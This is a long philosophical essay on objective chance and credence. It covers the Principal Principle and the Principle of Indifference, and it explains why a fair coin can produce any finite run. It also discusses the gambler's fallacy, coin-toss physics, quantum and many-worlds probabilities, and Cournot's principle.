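Hawthorne and colleagues object that this definition excludes far too much. The proposition that the sun will rise tomorrow is about the future, so it would be inadmissible when you consider whether it will rain this evening. But evidence can be inadmissible in Meacham's sense without changing what your credence should be. Suppose you hear of a coin tossed in 1900 that had a 50% chance of landing heads. Much of what you know about events since then is inadmissible relative to that chance. If that evidence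 is independent of how the coin landed, your credence in heads should still be 50%. The definition only means that we cannot assume this independence.

### Does the principle imply indifference?

The Principle of Indifference says that someone with no relevant evidence should divide her credence equally among the possibilities. It is much more controversial than the Principal Principle, and many who accept the Principal Principle reject it. In a 2017 article, Hawthorne and colleagues argue that this combination is unstable.

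Suppose you know only that a certain medical test has an 80% chance of coming out positive. Call a positive result A. A second test may also come out positive; call this F. You have no evidence about F or about any connection between the tests. The argument has three premises:

1. By the Principal Principle, your credence in A should be 0.8.
2. Learning F would not change this, because nothing you know makes F relevant to A.
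3. Learning that A is true if and only if F is true would not change it either, because you have no information about F.

The second and third premises come from two general conditions on admissibility, which Hawthorne and colleagues call Condition 1 and Condition 2. They prove Condition 1 from their definitions but defend Condition 2 as intuitive.

Let f be your credence in F. By the first two premises, A and F are independent, so your credences in the four possible results are as follows:

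| | F | not F |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 × f | 0.8 × (1 − f) |
| not A | 0.2 × f | 0.2 × (1 − f) |

Learning that the results agree leaves only the top left and bottom right cells. By the third premise, your credence in A must still be 0.8:

0.8f / (0.8f + 0.2(1 − f)) = 0.8

The only positive solution is f = 1/2. The same reasoning works for any chance of A strictly between 0 and 1, so your credence in F must be 1/2.

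The argument applies only if F is contingent and atomic, meaning it is not built from simpler propositions. Without this restriction, the argument would lead to a contradiction. Two atomic propositions, B and D, can be true or false in four combinations. If each combination had a credence of 1/2, the credences would add up to 2 instead of 1. A run of ten heads is also a combination of simpler propositions, so the argument does not require a credence of 1/2 in such a run.

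Its conclusion is also weaker than the full Principle of Indifference. Gallow (2020) shows in *The Principle of Indifference and the Principal Principle are Incompatible* that the full principle is inconsistent with the Principal Principle. Suppose the only atomic propositions are A and the proposition that A has a chance of 1/3. Full indifference gives each of the four combinations of truth values a credence of 1/4, so your credence in A, given that its chance is 1/3, would be 1/2. The Principal Principle requires it to be 1/3.

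Pettigrew (2017) replies that the argument fails however we understand the two conditions. They might follow from a separate account of admissibility. But if we define admissibility by independence, as above, Condition 2 is false. Suppose A and F are independent and have chances of 0.8 and 0.25. The chance of A given that the results agree is 0.2 / 0.35, or about 0.57, so their agreement is not independent of A. Alternatively, the conditions might be part of what "admissible" means. Pettigrew then argues that the intuitions supporting Condition 2 are unreliable, because they equally support similar principles that are inconsistent with it.

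The blog post also argues directly that the conclusion is false. Let F be the proposition that a sample of uranium will decay in the next hour. Without evidence, the chance of F could be anything from 0 to 1. Any weighted average of the possible chance functions satisfies Levi's rule, and many of these averages give F a credence other than 1/2.

Landes, Wallmann and Williamson (2021), in *The Principal Principle, admissibility, and normal informal standards of what is reasonable*, defend Condition 2 with a questionnaire modelled on Lewis's. A farmer knows that the next goat, Ashley, has a 70% chance of being brown. She then learns that Ashley and another goat, Francis, are identical twins, so one is brown if and only if the other is. If she knows nothing else about Francis, they say, her credence that Ashley is brown should remain 70%. They think this judgement has the same kind of support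 as the judgements behind the Principal Principle, so dismissing it undermines the principle too. They also reply to the objection from similar principles that an inconsistent generalization of Condition 2 does not discredit Condition 2 itself.

They also argue that Pettigrew's account makes the Principal Principle nearly vacuous. Suppose you know that a coin in Quito has a 50% chance of landing heads tomorrow, and that high tide at your local beach will be at 8:51. On Pettigrew's account, you could be 99% confident of heads if you started out with suitable beliefs about how the coin's chances depend on the tide. This is an odd result, but it seems less damaging than they suggest. The principle applies to reasonable initial credences, and Lewis never claimed it was the only test of what is reasonable. We can reject a baseless belief in a link between coins and tides without using the principle.

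Hart and Titelbaum describe a case that makes Condition 2 look less obvious. Speedy is one of six horses in a race, and your credence that each horse will win is 1/6. You then learn that a fair coin landed heads if and only if Speedy won. Your credence in heads should drop from 1/2 to 1/6. Landes and colleagues answer that the number of horses is relevant information about whether Speedy won, so Condition 2 does not apply. They are right, but the case shows that the effect of learning "A if and only if F" depends on how confident you already are of F.

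In the equation above, learning that the two tests agree leaves your credence in A unchanged only if your credence in F is 1/2. Once A and F are independent, Condition 2 therefore amounts to assuming that your credence in F is 1/2, which is what the argument was supposed to prove. In *Is it the Principal Principle that implies the Principle of Indifference?*, Gyenis and Wroński (2017) similarly show that the result can be derived without anything resembling the Principal Principle. Landes and colleagues respond that the Principal Principle and the two conditions explain why the required independence holds. But Condition 2 does not follow from the Principal Principle, so someone can match her credences to known chances and still have a credence other than 1/2 where she knows no chances.

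## Why a chance process can produce any finite run

Anyone who knows that a coin is fair has to allow that it might land heads any finite number of times in a row. The argument has five steps:

1. Each toss of a fair coin has a 1/2 chance of landing heads, whatever happened on earlier tosses.
2. Any particular sequence of n tosses therefore has a chance of (1/2)ⁿ, which is greater than zero.
3. By the Principal Principle, someone who knows this and has no news of the results should have a credence of (1/2)ⁿ in that sequence.
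4. Anything with a positive chance can happen.
5. So every sequence of n tosses can happen, including n heads, and she should not give any of them zero credence.

Few philosophers would object to using the Principal Principle here. The claim that anything with a positive chance can happen is disputed, because on a Humean account a long enough run of heads would mean that the coin had never been fair. The argument also assumes that earlier tosses of the coin don't affect later ones, which at least one famous mathematician rejected.

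### From one toss to many

Multiplying the chances in step 2 needs more justification than it usually gets. By the definition of conditional probability, the chance of two heads is the chance that the first toss lands heads, times the chance that the second does given that the first did. Both are chances before any toss. But the 1/2 in step 1 is the chance of heads on the second toss once the first is over.

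Lewis used the Principal Principle to connect chance and credence. Let A₁ and A₂ be the propositions that the first and second tosses land heads, H the history of the world before the first toss, and T the theory of chance.

1. Chances before the first toss equal credences given HT, so P(A₂ | A₁) = C(A₂ | A₁HT).
2. According to T, the chance of heads on the second toss will be 1/2 however the first toss goes. Call this proposition about the later chance X. Since A₁HT already implies X, C(A₂ | A₁HT) = C(A₂ | XA₁HT).
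3. Just before the second toss, A₁, H and T are all admissible. By the original principle, C(A₂ | XA₁HT) = 1/2.

So P(A₂ | A₁) = 1/2, and the chance of two heads is 1/2 × 1/2. By the same reasoning, each further toss multiplies the chance by 1/2. The chance of twenty heads in a row is 1 in 1,048,576, and the chance of a hundred is about 8 in 10³¹.

Coin tosses don't have to be independent for long runs to be possible. If a soft coin has a 1/2 chance of landing heads on the first toss, and that head raises the chance of another to 60%, the chance of two heads is 1/2 × 0.6, or 30%, instead of 25%. A finite run of heads has a positive chance as long as each head has a positive chance given the heads before it.

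### Mixed sequences are just as improbable

Here is one possible result of twenty tosses:

HTTHTHHHTTHTHTTHHTHT

Any particular sequence of twenty fair coin tosses has the same chance as twenty heads, because every toss contributes a factor of 1/2 whichever way it lands. If someone wrote down a sequence in advance and then tossed it, that would be as remarkable as tossing twenty heads.

A mixed sequence of heads and tails seems more likely than a run of twenty heads because it resembles so many other sequences. Of the 1,048,576 possible sequences of twenty tosses, 184,756 have exactly ten heads and only one has twenty. The chance of getting exactly ten heads is therefore about 18%, but each sequence with ten heads is as improbable as the run of twenty.

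The French mathematician Jean d'Alembert disputed the usual arithmetic of runs for about two decades. According to *Problem 13*, a modern commentary on the dispute, he insisted in 1761 that tails must be more likely than heads after three heads in a row. In 1767 he granted that an unbroken run and a specified mixed sequence are equally possible mathematically. But he thought some things are mathematically possible but physically impossible, such as throwing two sixes with a pair of dice a hundred times running.

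In 1780 d'Alembert argued from experience, comparing runs to human lifespans. A hundred healthy people born together could all reach old age, since each of them could, but we know from experience that they do not, and sellers of annuities rely on this. He thought experience also showed that the same event never happens a great many times in a row, and he asked why the theory of probability did not account for this.

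Annuity sellers use records of deaths to estimate how likely a person is to reach a given age. If each of a hundred people has some chance of reaching 80, and their lifespans are independent, there is a tiny but positive chance that all of them will, so the comparison with annuities does not show that long runs are impossible.

We should expect never to have seen a fair coin land heads a hundred times in a row, whether or not such a run is possible, so the fact that nobody has seen one does not count against the argument. If eight billion people each tossed a coin every second for a century, the chance of a hundred heads in a row appearing anywhere in their results would be less than 2 in 100 billion. The chance of getting all heads in a hundred tosses is about 8 in 10³¹. If that were small enough to make a sequence physically impossible, no sequence of a hundred tosses could occur, since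 they all have the same chance.

### The chance of a given frequency

The number of heads matters more often than their order. Suppose that each of n tosses has the same chance h of landing heads, whatever happened before. Any particular sequence with k heads has k factors of h and n − k factors of 1 − h, so its chance is hᵏ(1 − h)ⁿ⁻ᵏ. To find the chance of getting k heads in any order, multiply this by the number of sequences that contain k heads:

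P(k heads) = [n! / (k! × (n − k)!)] × hᵏ × (1 − h)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

Here n! means n × (n − 1) × … × 1, and 0! counts as 1. The part in square brackets is the number of ways to choose which k of the n tosses land heads. Lewis wrote the formula using the frequency f = k/n, so his version has fn in place of k. He gave the chance of exactly seven heads in eleven tosses as an example of a chance that makes sense. For a fair coin, 330 of the 2,048 possible sequences have exactly seven heads, so the chance is about 16%.

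The formula is largest for frequencies close to h. To see why, compare the chance of k + 1 heads with the chance of k heads:

P(k + 1 heads) / P(k heads) = [(n − k) / (k + 1)] × [h / (1 − h)]

This ratio is greater than 1 while k + 1 is less than (n + 1)h, and less than 1 once k + 1 is greater. As the number of heads increases, its chance therefore rises until the frequency is about h and then falls. With a fair coin, the ratio falls from about 1 at a frequency of 50% to about 2/3 at 60%. In 100 tosses, going from 50% to 60% takes ten extra heads, so the chance is multiplied by ten ratios in this range. In 1,000 tosses it takes a hundred extra heads, so the chance is multiplied by a hundred such ratios, and the peak therefore becomes sharper as n grows.

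For a fair coin, the formula gives these chances:

| Tosses | Exactly half heads | 40% to 60% heads | At least 60% heads | All heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 24.6% | 65.6% | 37.7% | 1 in 1,024 |
| 100 | 8.0% | 96.5% | 2.8% | about 8 in 10³¹ |
| 1,000 | 2.5% | over 99.9999999% | about 1 in 7.3 billion | about 9 in 10³⁰² |

None of these chances is zero. If h is strictly between 0 and 1, every factor in the formula is positive, so every frequency that n tosses can produce has a positive chance. The chances of extreme frequencies approach zero as n grows but never reach it.

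### The law of large numbers

The sharpening peak illustrates the law of large numbers. For any margin around h, however narrow, the chance that the frequency of heads falls within it approaches 1 as the number of independent tosses grows. Lewis remarked that "that much of frequentism is true". He also pointed out that this connection between chance and frequency follows from the Principal Principle, as does his objection to equating the two.

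The law makes a frequency near h very probable after many tosses, but not certain after any finite number. It also does not imply that heads and tails will come out exactly equal. As the table shows, the chance of exactly half heads falls from 24.6% in 10 tosses to 2.5% in 1,000.

The gap between the number of heads and the number of tails tends to grow with more tosses. It averages about 8 after 100 tosses and about 80 after 10,000. But as a share of all the tosses, the average gap shrinks from about 8% to about 0.8%, and the law of large numbers concerns only the share.

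The law of large numbers does not require later tosses to make up for earlier ones. Suppose a fair coin lands heads on its first twenty tosses. In the next thousand tosses, we should expect about 500 heads, for a total of 520 in 1,020, or 51%. If we toss it a million more times rather than a thousand, we should expect a total frequency of about 50.001%. The frequency approaches one half because the twenty early heads become a negligible part of the total.

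### The gambler's fallacy

People who expect later tosses to make up for earlier ones commit the gambler's fallacy. *Gambler's Ruin?* (Johnson and Atkinson, 2019) gives the classic example of believing that after a long run of heads, a tail is more likely than another head.

The best-known story about the fallacy comes from the casino at Monte Carlo. Fallacy Files' *The Gambler's Fallacy* quotes the account in Darrell Huff and Irving Geis's *How to Take a Chance* (1959). On 18 August 1913, they write, a roulette wheel landed on black 26 times in a row. From about the fifteenth black, players rushed to bet on red, doubling and tripling their stakes. After the twentieth, they thought there was "not a chance in a million" of another black. The casino made millions of francs. Huff and Geis wrote 46 years after the event, so the details may not be exact.

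A standard European roulette wheel has 37 pockets, 18 of them black. If the wheel was fair, the chance of 26 blacks in 26 spins was about 1 in 137 million.

The players' "chance in a million" was roughly right before the first spin, when the chance that the next 21 would all land on black was about 1 in 3.7 million. But after twenty blacks, only one spin remained, and black and red each had a chance of 18/37, or about 49%. Twenty blacks followed by a red are exactly as improbable as 21 blacks, so the improbability of the whole run gave no reason to prefer red.

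The players' reasoning would have been sound for cards drawn from a deck without replacement. An ordinary deck has 26 black cards and 26 red ones, so each black card drawn makes the next one more likely to be red, and after 26 blacks the next card must be red. A roulette wheel has the same pockets on every spin, so earlier blacks do not make red more likely.

By the Principal Principle, someone who remains certain that the wheel is fair should keep her credence in black at 18/37. If she begins to suspect that it isn't, the run is evidence of a bias towards black, which is a reason to bet on black rather than red.

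### How often extreme runs happen

A run that is very unlikely for any one person can be likely to happen to someone in a large group. If a million people each toss a fair coin twenty times, the chance that none of them gets twenty heads is (1 − 1/1,048,576)^1,000,000, or about 39%, so the chance that at least one of them does is about 61%. With about 727,000 people, that chance would be 50%.

One person can also get twenty heads in a row by tossing for long enough. Let W be the average number of tosses this takes and V the average for nineteen. After the first run of nineteen heads, she tosses once more. Half the time she gets the twentieth head, and half the time she gets a tail and has to start again. So W = V + 1 + W/2, which gives W = 2V + 2. A single head takes 2 tosses on average, so two heads in a row take 6, three take 14, and so on. *A coin flip game and generalizations of Fibonacci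 numbers* (Huang, 2025) proves the general formula, 2ᵏ⁺¹ − 2 tosses for k heads in a row.

A fair coin takes an average of 2,097,150 tosses to produce twenty heads in a row, which is a little over 24 days at one toss a second without a break. For a hundred heads in a row, a machine making a billion tosses a second would need about 80 trillion years on average, thousands of times the age of the universe.

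Huang also shows that the average wait for nineteen heads followed by a tail is 1,048,576 tosses, about half the wait for twenty heads. Any given twenty tosses are still equally likely to produce either sequence, and over a long series both turn up equally often. The waits differ because runs of heads can overlap. For example, 21 heads in a row contain two runs of twenty. Runs of twenty heads therefore tend to come in clusters with longer gaps between them, while copies of nineteen heads and a tail cannot overlap. Johnson and Atkinson prove that the average wait for any specified sequence of m tosses is between 2ᵐ and 2ᵐ⁺¹ − 2, and that a sequence of all heads reaches the upper limit.

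In one example, a gambler pays 5 euros and receives one euro for each toss it takes until a pair of results he has chosen appears. He thinks that heads and tails must even out, so a tail followed by a head should appear sooner than two heads. He therefore bets on two heads. This is the right choice because two heads take six tosses on average, while a tail followed by a head takes four. But his reason is wrong. The difference arises because pairs of heads can overlap, not because heads and tails tend to even out.

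The longest run of heads in N tosses of a fair coin is typically about log₂ N, according to *Why should one expect to find long runs of (non)-Ramanujan primes ?* (2012), which uses coin tosses to model patterns in the prime numbers. This is about ten heads for a thousand tosses and twenty for a million. Doubling the number of tosses adds only about one head to the longest run.

A better documented case than the one at Monte Carlo comes from craps, a game played with two dice. On 23 May 2009, at a casino in Atlantic City, Patricia DeMauro kept the dice for 154 rolls over 4 hours and 18 minutes. It was her second time playing. An opening roll of 4, 5, 6, 8, 9 or 10 becomes the player's "point". She then rolls until she gets either the point again, which starts a new round, or a 7, which ends her turn. Ethier and Hoppe (2009), in *A world record in Atlantic City*, calculate that the chance of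 a turn lasting at least 154 rolls is 1 in 5.59 billion.

One early estimate of the chance of a 154-roll turn was 1 in 1.56 trillion. Ethier and Hoppe call this "the right answer to the wrong question" because it is the chance of rolling no 7 in 154 rolls. A long turn can include several 7s, since a 7 on an opening roll does not end the turn. Even the correct figure applies only to a single turn chosen in advance. Casino players take a great many turns, so the chance that someone would eventually roll this long is higher.

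The figure also depends on the chance assigned to each roll. *Testing for dice control at craps* (2025) considers a player skilled enough to reduce the chance of a 7 from 1/6 to 1/8 on the rolls where it would end the turn. The chance of lasting 154 rolls then rises to about 1 in 11 million or 1 in 13 million, depending on how the player's skill affects the other totals.

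## Whether anything is fundamentally chancy

The calculations for coins, roulette wheels and dice all assumed that each trial has a chance strictly between 0 and 1. An outcome is fundamentally chancy if the complete past and the laws of nature together do not determine it. If the laws are deterministic, nothing is chancy in this sense. In that case, the past and the laws already determine, before Anna begins twenty tosses, whether she will get twenty heads, and Ben is uncertain only because of his ignorance.

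### The physics of a coin toss

Lewis thought a coin toss was a genuine chance process because air resistance depends partly on chemical bonds that form and break by chance between the coin and air molecules. He was less sure that anyone could design a toss with a chance of exactly 50%.

Physicists usually leave these bonds out and treat the coin's flight as deterministic. *Probability, physics, and the coin toss* (Mahadevan and Yong 2011) describes a model that Joseph Keller analysed in 1986. The coin has no thickness, turns end over end without air resistance and lands without bouncing. Its upward speed determines how long it stays in the air, and its spin then determines how many turns it makes in that time. If the number of turns is within a quarter turn of a whole number, the coin lands with the same side up as when it started.

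For example, a coin that spins 20 times a second for half a second makes 10 turns and lands on its starting side. At 21 turns a second it makes 10.5 turns and lands on the other side, so a 5% change in spin reverses the result. At 40 turns a second, a 2.5% change is enough. As speed and spin increase, the launches that give heads and tails alternate in narrower and narrower bands, and the variation in a person's tosses covers both almost equally. Keller proved that the two sides become exactly equally likely only in the limit of infinite speed and spin.

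In 2007, Persi Diaconis, Susan Holmes and Richard Montgomery extended the model to coins that wobble. Bayesian Spectacles' *Why a Flipped Coin Favors the Side It Started On* (2026) explains their result by imagining an arrow that sticks out of the face that is up at the start. During the flight, the arrow circles around a fixed direction, the coin's angular momentum, at a constant angle ψ. The height of its tip is

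cos²ψ + sin²ψ × cos θ,

where θ is how far around the circle the arrow has gone. If the coin turns perfectly end over end, ψ is 90°, the first term is zero and the arrow points up exactly half the time. Otherwise the first term is positive, so the starting side faces up for more than half of each cycle. If the catch is equally likely to come at any point in the cycle, the chance of landing on the starting side is

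1/2 + (1/π) × arcsin(cot²ψ)

for angles between 45° and 135°. At 80° this is about 51%, and at 60° about 61%. Outside that range the coin never turns over at all. From high-speed recordings of people's tosses, Diaconis and his colleagues predicted a figure of about 51% for ordinary tossing.

Bartoš, Sarafoglou and colleagues (2023), in *Fair coins tend to land on the same side they started*, tested this prediction with 350,757 tosses. Forty-eight people tossed 44 kinds of coin, mostly in sequences of 100, and filmed themselves. They chose the first starting side of each sequence at random, caught the coin in their hand, and started each later toss from the side that had just landed up. The coin landed on its starting side 178,079 times, or 50.77%. That is about 2,700 more than half. If the chance were 50%, the typical deviation would be about 300. Heads came up 50.01% of the time, so there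 was no sign of a bias towards heads.

Individual same-side rates ranged from 48.7% to 60.1%, and the overall bias declined as people made more tosses. Practice may have reduced the wobble, though Bartoš and colleagues could not rule out tiredness or waning attention. The tossers also knew the hypothesis, so some could have influenced their results, though the researchers think this is unlikely. The overall same-side rate was still 50.6% without the four people with the highest rates.

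When people toss this way, each head makes another head slightly more likely, so the tosses are not independent. At the average rate, the chance of twenty heads from a heads-up start is about 1 in 770,000 instead of 1 in 1,048,576. For someone whose true rate was 60.1%, it would be about 1 in 26,000.

The experiment does not show that coin tosses are fundamentally chancy. In the model, the exact launch and the moment of the catch determine the result, and probability comes in only because these vary from toss to toss. Diaconis and his colleagues also built a machine that removes this variation and, according to the Mathematical Association of America (MAA 2009), could make the coin land heads every time. A run of a hundred heads from that machine would therefore involve no luck.

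Lewis could still be right that real tosses involve some chance, in the air or in the tosser's nerves and muscles. But a tiny disturbance in the air would probably change the result only if the coin was close to the boundary between two bands. So the chance of heads might be near 1/2 before Anna moves her thumb and near 0 or 1 once the coin has left her hand.

### Chance in a deterministic world

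Schaffer, in *Deterministic Chance?* (2007), defends Lewis's view that chance is incompatible with determinism, arguing that in a deterministic world only chances of 0 and 1 could do what chance is supposed to do. Glynn, in *Deterministic Chance* (2010), sets out the argument before rejecting it. Suppose the laws are deterministic, Anna's next toss will in fact land heads, and someone claims that the chance of heads is 1/2. This claim conflicts with three principles about chance:

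- **Credence.** The complete past and the laws imply heads, so a reasonable credence in heads given both is 1. By Lewis's second version of the Principal Principle, the chance must also be 1.
- **Possibility.** If tails has a positive chance, some possible world has the same past and the same laws but the coin lands tails. Under deterministic laws there is no such world.
- **Laws.** The past and the laws should together imply what the chance is. Here they imply a chance of 1.

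If the toss will land tails, the same reasoning gives heads a chance of 0.

On Schaffer's view, the Principal Principle still applies to coins but barely constrains credences about them. Ben knows that the chance of heads is either 0 or 1, so his credence in heads must equal his credence that the chance is 1. The principle does not require that credence to be 1/2, nor does it require his credence in twenty heads to be about one in a million. The latter would need some other justification, such as the record of similar coins.

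The main reply comes from statistical mechanics, which explains heat through the motions of particles. Loewer (2001), in *Determinism and Chance*, uses the philosopher David Albert's version of the theory. Albert combines deterministic laws of motion with the claim that the universe began in a highly ordered state, and adds a uniform probability distribution over the exact arrangements of particles compatible with that beginning. The laws of motion alone do not explain why ice melts in warm water, because they allow some arrangements of particles that would produce a larger block of ice in warmer water. The distribution makes those arrangements overwhelmingly improbable.

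Loewer argues that these probabilities cannot just be degrees of belief, because our ignorance of where the particles are cannot explain why the ice melts, and it would be a law that ice melts in warm water whatever anyone believed. He concludes that the probabilities are objective chances, on Lewis's own best-system account of chance. Frigg and Hoefer (2015), in *The best Humean system for statistical mechanics*, also defend them as Humean chances. This defence is not available to those who reject Humean accounts of laws, and *The Past Hypothesis and the Nature of Physical Laws* (2020) describes chance under determinism as an open problem for them.

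Glynn answers Schaffer by making chance relative to a level of description. In Mendel's genetics, if two pea plants each carry two different versions of the gene for shape and of the gene for colour, each of their offspring has a 25% chance of carrying two matching versions of each gene. The laws of particle physics might give the same outcome a chance of 0 or 1. The two figures do not conflict if they are chances at different levels.

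In *Chance and Context*, Handfield and Wilson (2014) trace the problem to Lewis's decision to count the complete past, in unlimited detail, as admissible evidence. They propose counting only evidence that people could have, which depends on the context. A coin can then have a 1/2 chance of heads even if its exact launch guarantees tails. Someone who knows a chance based on more detailed evidence should use it instead of one based on less detailed evidence, so a person who had measured the launch precisely should not rely on the 1/2.

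This seems a good account of how people use chances in casinos and laboratories, but it weakens the claim that anything with a positive chance can happen. A run of twenty heads could have a positive chance even if the complete past and the laws rule it out. The run "can" happen only in the sense that it is compatible with the less detailed facts on which the chance is based. In *Chance, Possibility, and Explanation*, Emery also argues that chance can stay connected to possibility without indeterminism. This weaker possibility is enough that Ben should not give the run zero credence, because he cannot know the details that would rule it out.

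### Radioactive decay and quantum measurement

Radioactive decay is a stronger candidate for fundamental chance. Brown and Ben Porath (2020), in *Everettian probabilities, the Deutsch-Wallace theorem and the Principal Principle*, cite an estimate of 5,700 years, give or take 30, for the half-life of carbon-14. On the usual view, each atom has a 1/2 chance of decaying in that time, independently of the others. The chance that twenty such atoms all survive for 5,700 years is therefore the same as the chance of twenty heads in a row with a fair coin.

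Quantum measurements behave similarly. Measuring an electron's spin, a property of the particle, along any direction always gives one of two results, "up" or "down". If the electron has a definite spin along one direction, a measurement at right angles to it gives each result with probability 1/2. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes such probabilities as among the best candidates for chance, partly because of a theorem John Bell published in 1964. The theorem shows that results for certain pairs of separated particles cannot simply reveal properties that each particle already had on its own, but it does not exclude theories in which distant particles influence each other.

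Physicists disagree about what happens in a measurement. The Schrödinger equation, which describes how the quantum state of a system changes over time, is deterministic, but according to collapse theories it does not always hold. Loewer's *David Lewis' Humean Theory of Objective Chance* gives the example of the GRW theory, named after Ghirardi, Rimini and Weber. In this theory, the state follows the equation most of the time, but at every moment it has some chance of collapsing abruptly into a more concentrated one. Two systems with exactly the same past can therefore have different futures. If such a theory is true, twenty "up" results in a row are possible given the entire past and the laws.

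Bohmian mechanics has no collapse and no fundamental chance. Particles always have exact positions, and two deterministic laws govern the quantum state and the particles' motion. Whether twenty measurements will all give "up" depends on where the particles were at the beginning of the universe. The theory adds a probability distribution over those initial positions, which Loewer treats as he treats the one in statistical mechanics. But while better instruments can improve a prediction about a coin, someone who adopts the Bohmian distribution as her credences can never learn enough about the positions to improve on the usual quantum odds.

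Bohmian mechanics, which is deterministic, also reproduces the standard predictions of quantum mechanics, so a long record of decays that fits those predictions cannot show that decay is fundamentally chancy. *Determinism Beyond Time Evolution* (2021) raises the further possibility that laws fix the whole of history at once even though the past alone does not fix the future. Quantum mechanics could then be indeterministic in the ordinary sense without involving any fundamental chance.

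### Many worlds and the Deutsch–Wallace argument

The physicist Hugh Everett proposed in 1957 that the Schrödinger equation always holds and every possible result of a measurement occurs. When Anna measures a spin, the world divides into branches where she sees "up" and branches where she sees "down". Each branch has a weight, calculated from the quantum state. Saunders (2021) explains in *The Everett Interpretation* that repeated measurements produce branches for every possible sequence of results. If "up" and "down" have equal weight, twenty measurements produce 1,048,576 sequences, each with a weight of 1/1,048,576. One of these sequences is twenty "ups", and on this view it happens in some branch, as does every other run the quantum state allows.

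The weights matter because counting sequences would give the wrong probabilities. Suppose "up" has a weight of 0.9 in each of 100 measurements. About 96% of the possible sequences contain between 40 and 60 "ups", but their combined weight is about 3 in 10¹⁵. Nearly all the weight belongs to sequences with around 90 "ups", which match what quantum mechanics predicts.

Observers in the low-weight branches will be misled about quantum mechanics. Saunders replies that they are just unlucky, and that a large enough universe with only one branch would contain unlucky observers too. He also answers the complaint that nobody can be uncertain when every result is sure to occur. If Anna keeps her eyes closed after a measurement, she does not yet know which branch she is in. She can be certain that some branch contains twenty "ups" and still have a credence of only 1/1,048,576 that she is in it.

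It remains to explain why her credence should match the weight. The physicist David Deutsch offered an argument in 1999, and the philosopher David Wallace later developed it from weaker assumptions. In outline, it goes as follows:

1. Suppose "up" and "down" have equal weights. One bet pays Anna $100 for "up" and another pays her $100 for "down".
2. Either bet leaves her $100 richer in branches with half the weight and no richer in the other half. If she cares only about the money, she has no reason to prefer one bet to the other, so she should treat the two results as equally probable.
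3. Suppose instead that the weights are 2/3 and 1/3. A further measurement can divide the heavier part into two parts of 1/3 each. The reasoning for equal weights now applies to all three parts, so she should treat the heavier result as twice as probable.

According to Wallace, a similar argument from the symmetry of a coin has a gap. Only one side lands up, so something must break the symmetry, and an account of what breaks it has to assume probabilities again. In Everett's theory, both results occur and the symmetry remains.

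The main objection is that the argument assumes too much about what rationality requires. Step 2 assumes that Anna should not care how a measurement is carried out as long as the payoffs and weights are the same. Wallace derives this indifference from more basic conditions on rational preference, but Brown and Ben Porath are not convinced. They see nothing obviously irrational in letting the probability of a result depend on what else is measured with it.

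Deutsch and Wallace also disagree about what they have proved. Wallace regards the weights as objective chances and the theorem as a justification of the Principal Principle. Deutsch thinks probability statements in quantum mechanics are ultimately about how rational people would act. Brown and Ben Porath find no objective probabilities in Deutsch's proof and deny that the theorem justifies the Principal Principle. If Deutsch is right, Anna should still bet on twenty "ups" at odds of about a million to one, but there is no separate objective chance that her credence should match.

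## What to believe about a long run before and after it happens

Someone who knows that a coin is fair should have a credence of only about 9 in 10³⁰² that its next 1,000 tosses will all land heads. Most people would say that this won't happen, and several founders of modern probability theory would have agreed.

### Cournot's principle

Cournot's principle is that an event of very small probability, singled out in advance, will not happen. *The Sources of Kolmogorov's Grundbegriffe* (Shafer and Vovk, 2006) traces the idea to Jacob Bernoulli, who in 1713 treated very high probabilities as moral certainty. In 1777 the naturalist Buffon set the level of moral certainty at 9,999 in 10,000. The French mathematician and economist Antoine Augustin Cournot, for whom the principle is named, argued in 1843 that a heavy cone could in theory balance on its tip, but that the probability is so small that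 we should call this physically impossible.

Cournot also gave the principle a more ambitious role, which was to make claims about chance testable. The claim that a coin has a 1/2 chance of heads is compatible with every possible record of tosses, so we can test it only if we treat some records as ruled out. For a million tosses of a fair coin, the chance that the frequency of heads falls below 49% or above 51% is less than 1 in 10⁸⁰. If we assume that something so improbable will not happen, the claim implies that the frequency will be between 49% and 51%, which we can check by counting. The French mathematician Paul Lévy thought the principle was the only connection between probability theory and the real world.

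Émile Borel, another French mathematician, proposed rules of thumb for when a probability is negligible, with different thresholds for different purposes. According to the TalkOrigins Archive, he concluded from a rate of one traffic death per million people in Paris that a probability of one in a million is negligible on a human scale. He divided this by a billion, a rough figure for the world's population, to get a terrestrial threshold. For questions such as whether the laws of physics might be wrong, he used a much smaller cosmic threshold.

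| Scale | Borel's threshold | Shortest run of heads below it |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 1 in 10⁶ | 20 |
| Terrestrial | 1 in 10¹⁵ | 50 |
| Cosmic | 1 in 10⁵⁰ | 167 |

We must name the event in advance. Patricia DeMauro's record turn at craps was extremely improbable, but nobody had picked it out beforehand. *Impugning Randomness, Convincingly* (2016) adds that we must specify the trial too. If we name enough improbable events, or repeat the trial often enough, one of them will probably occur.

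*On the nineteenth-century origins of significance testing and p-hacking* (Shafer, 2026) describes how Joseph Fourier popularized a standard of practical certainty in the 1820s, which treated an error with a probability of about 1 in 45,000 as practically impossible. Others then searched official figures for striking differences and applied such tests to whatever they found. This abuse did so much damage that French statisticians had almost forgotten the theory behind the tests by the end of the century.

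Taken literally, Cournot's principle contradicts the Principal Principle, because someone who is certain that a run will not happen gives it zero credence. But Andrei Kolmogorov, who adopted a version of Cournot's principle in 1933, wrote only that we can be "practically certain" that such an event will not happen. *The universal measure of probabilistically nonrandom objects* (2026) treats this as a matter of degree, so that the smaller an event's probability, the more strongly we expect it not to happen. This version agrees with the Principal Principle, since a person whose credence in a run is 9 in 10³⁰² expects very strongly that it will not happen.

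### Why small chances cannot be rounded down to zero

Borel's human threshold doesn't work as a rule for belief. If we gave zero credence to anything with a chance below one in a million, we would have to give zero credence to every particular sequence of twenty fair tosses, since each has a chance of 1 in 1,048,576. But one of those sequences must occur, so our credences in them have to add up to 1, and under this rule they would add up to 0.

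A lower threshold only postpones the problem. With Borel's cosmic threshold, the same contradiction arises for sequences of 167 tosses.

The rule also conflicts with conditionalizing. Before twenty tosses, the rule gives zero credence to all twenty landing heads. If the first toss lands heads, the chance of the full run rises to 1 in 524,288, which is above the threshold, so the rule now requires a positive credence. But conditionalizing can never raise a credence from zero.

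Philosophers know a version of this problem as the lottery paradox. In a fair lottery with a thousand tickets, it seems reasonable to believe of each ticket that it will lose, but these beliefs together imply that no ticket will win. *The non-mathematical section of Kolmogorov's Grundbegriffe* (Vovk, 2026) points out that Kolmogorov had already blocked the paradox. He remarked that if two claims are each practically certain, we can be practically certain of both together, though slightly less so, but that if there are very many such claims, we can conclude nothing about all of them together.

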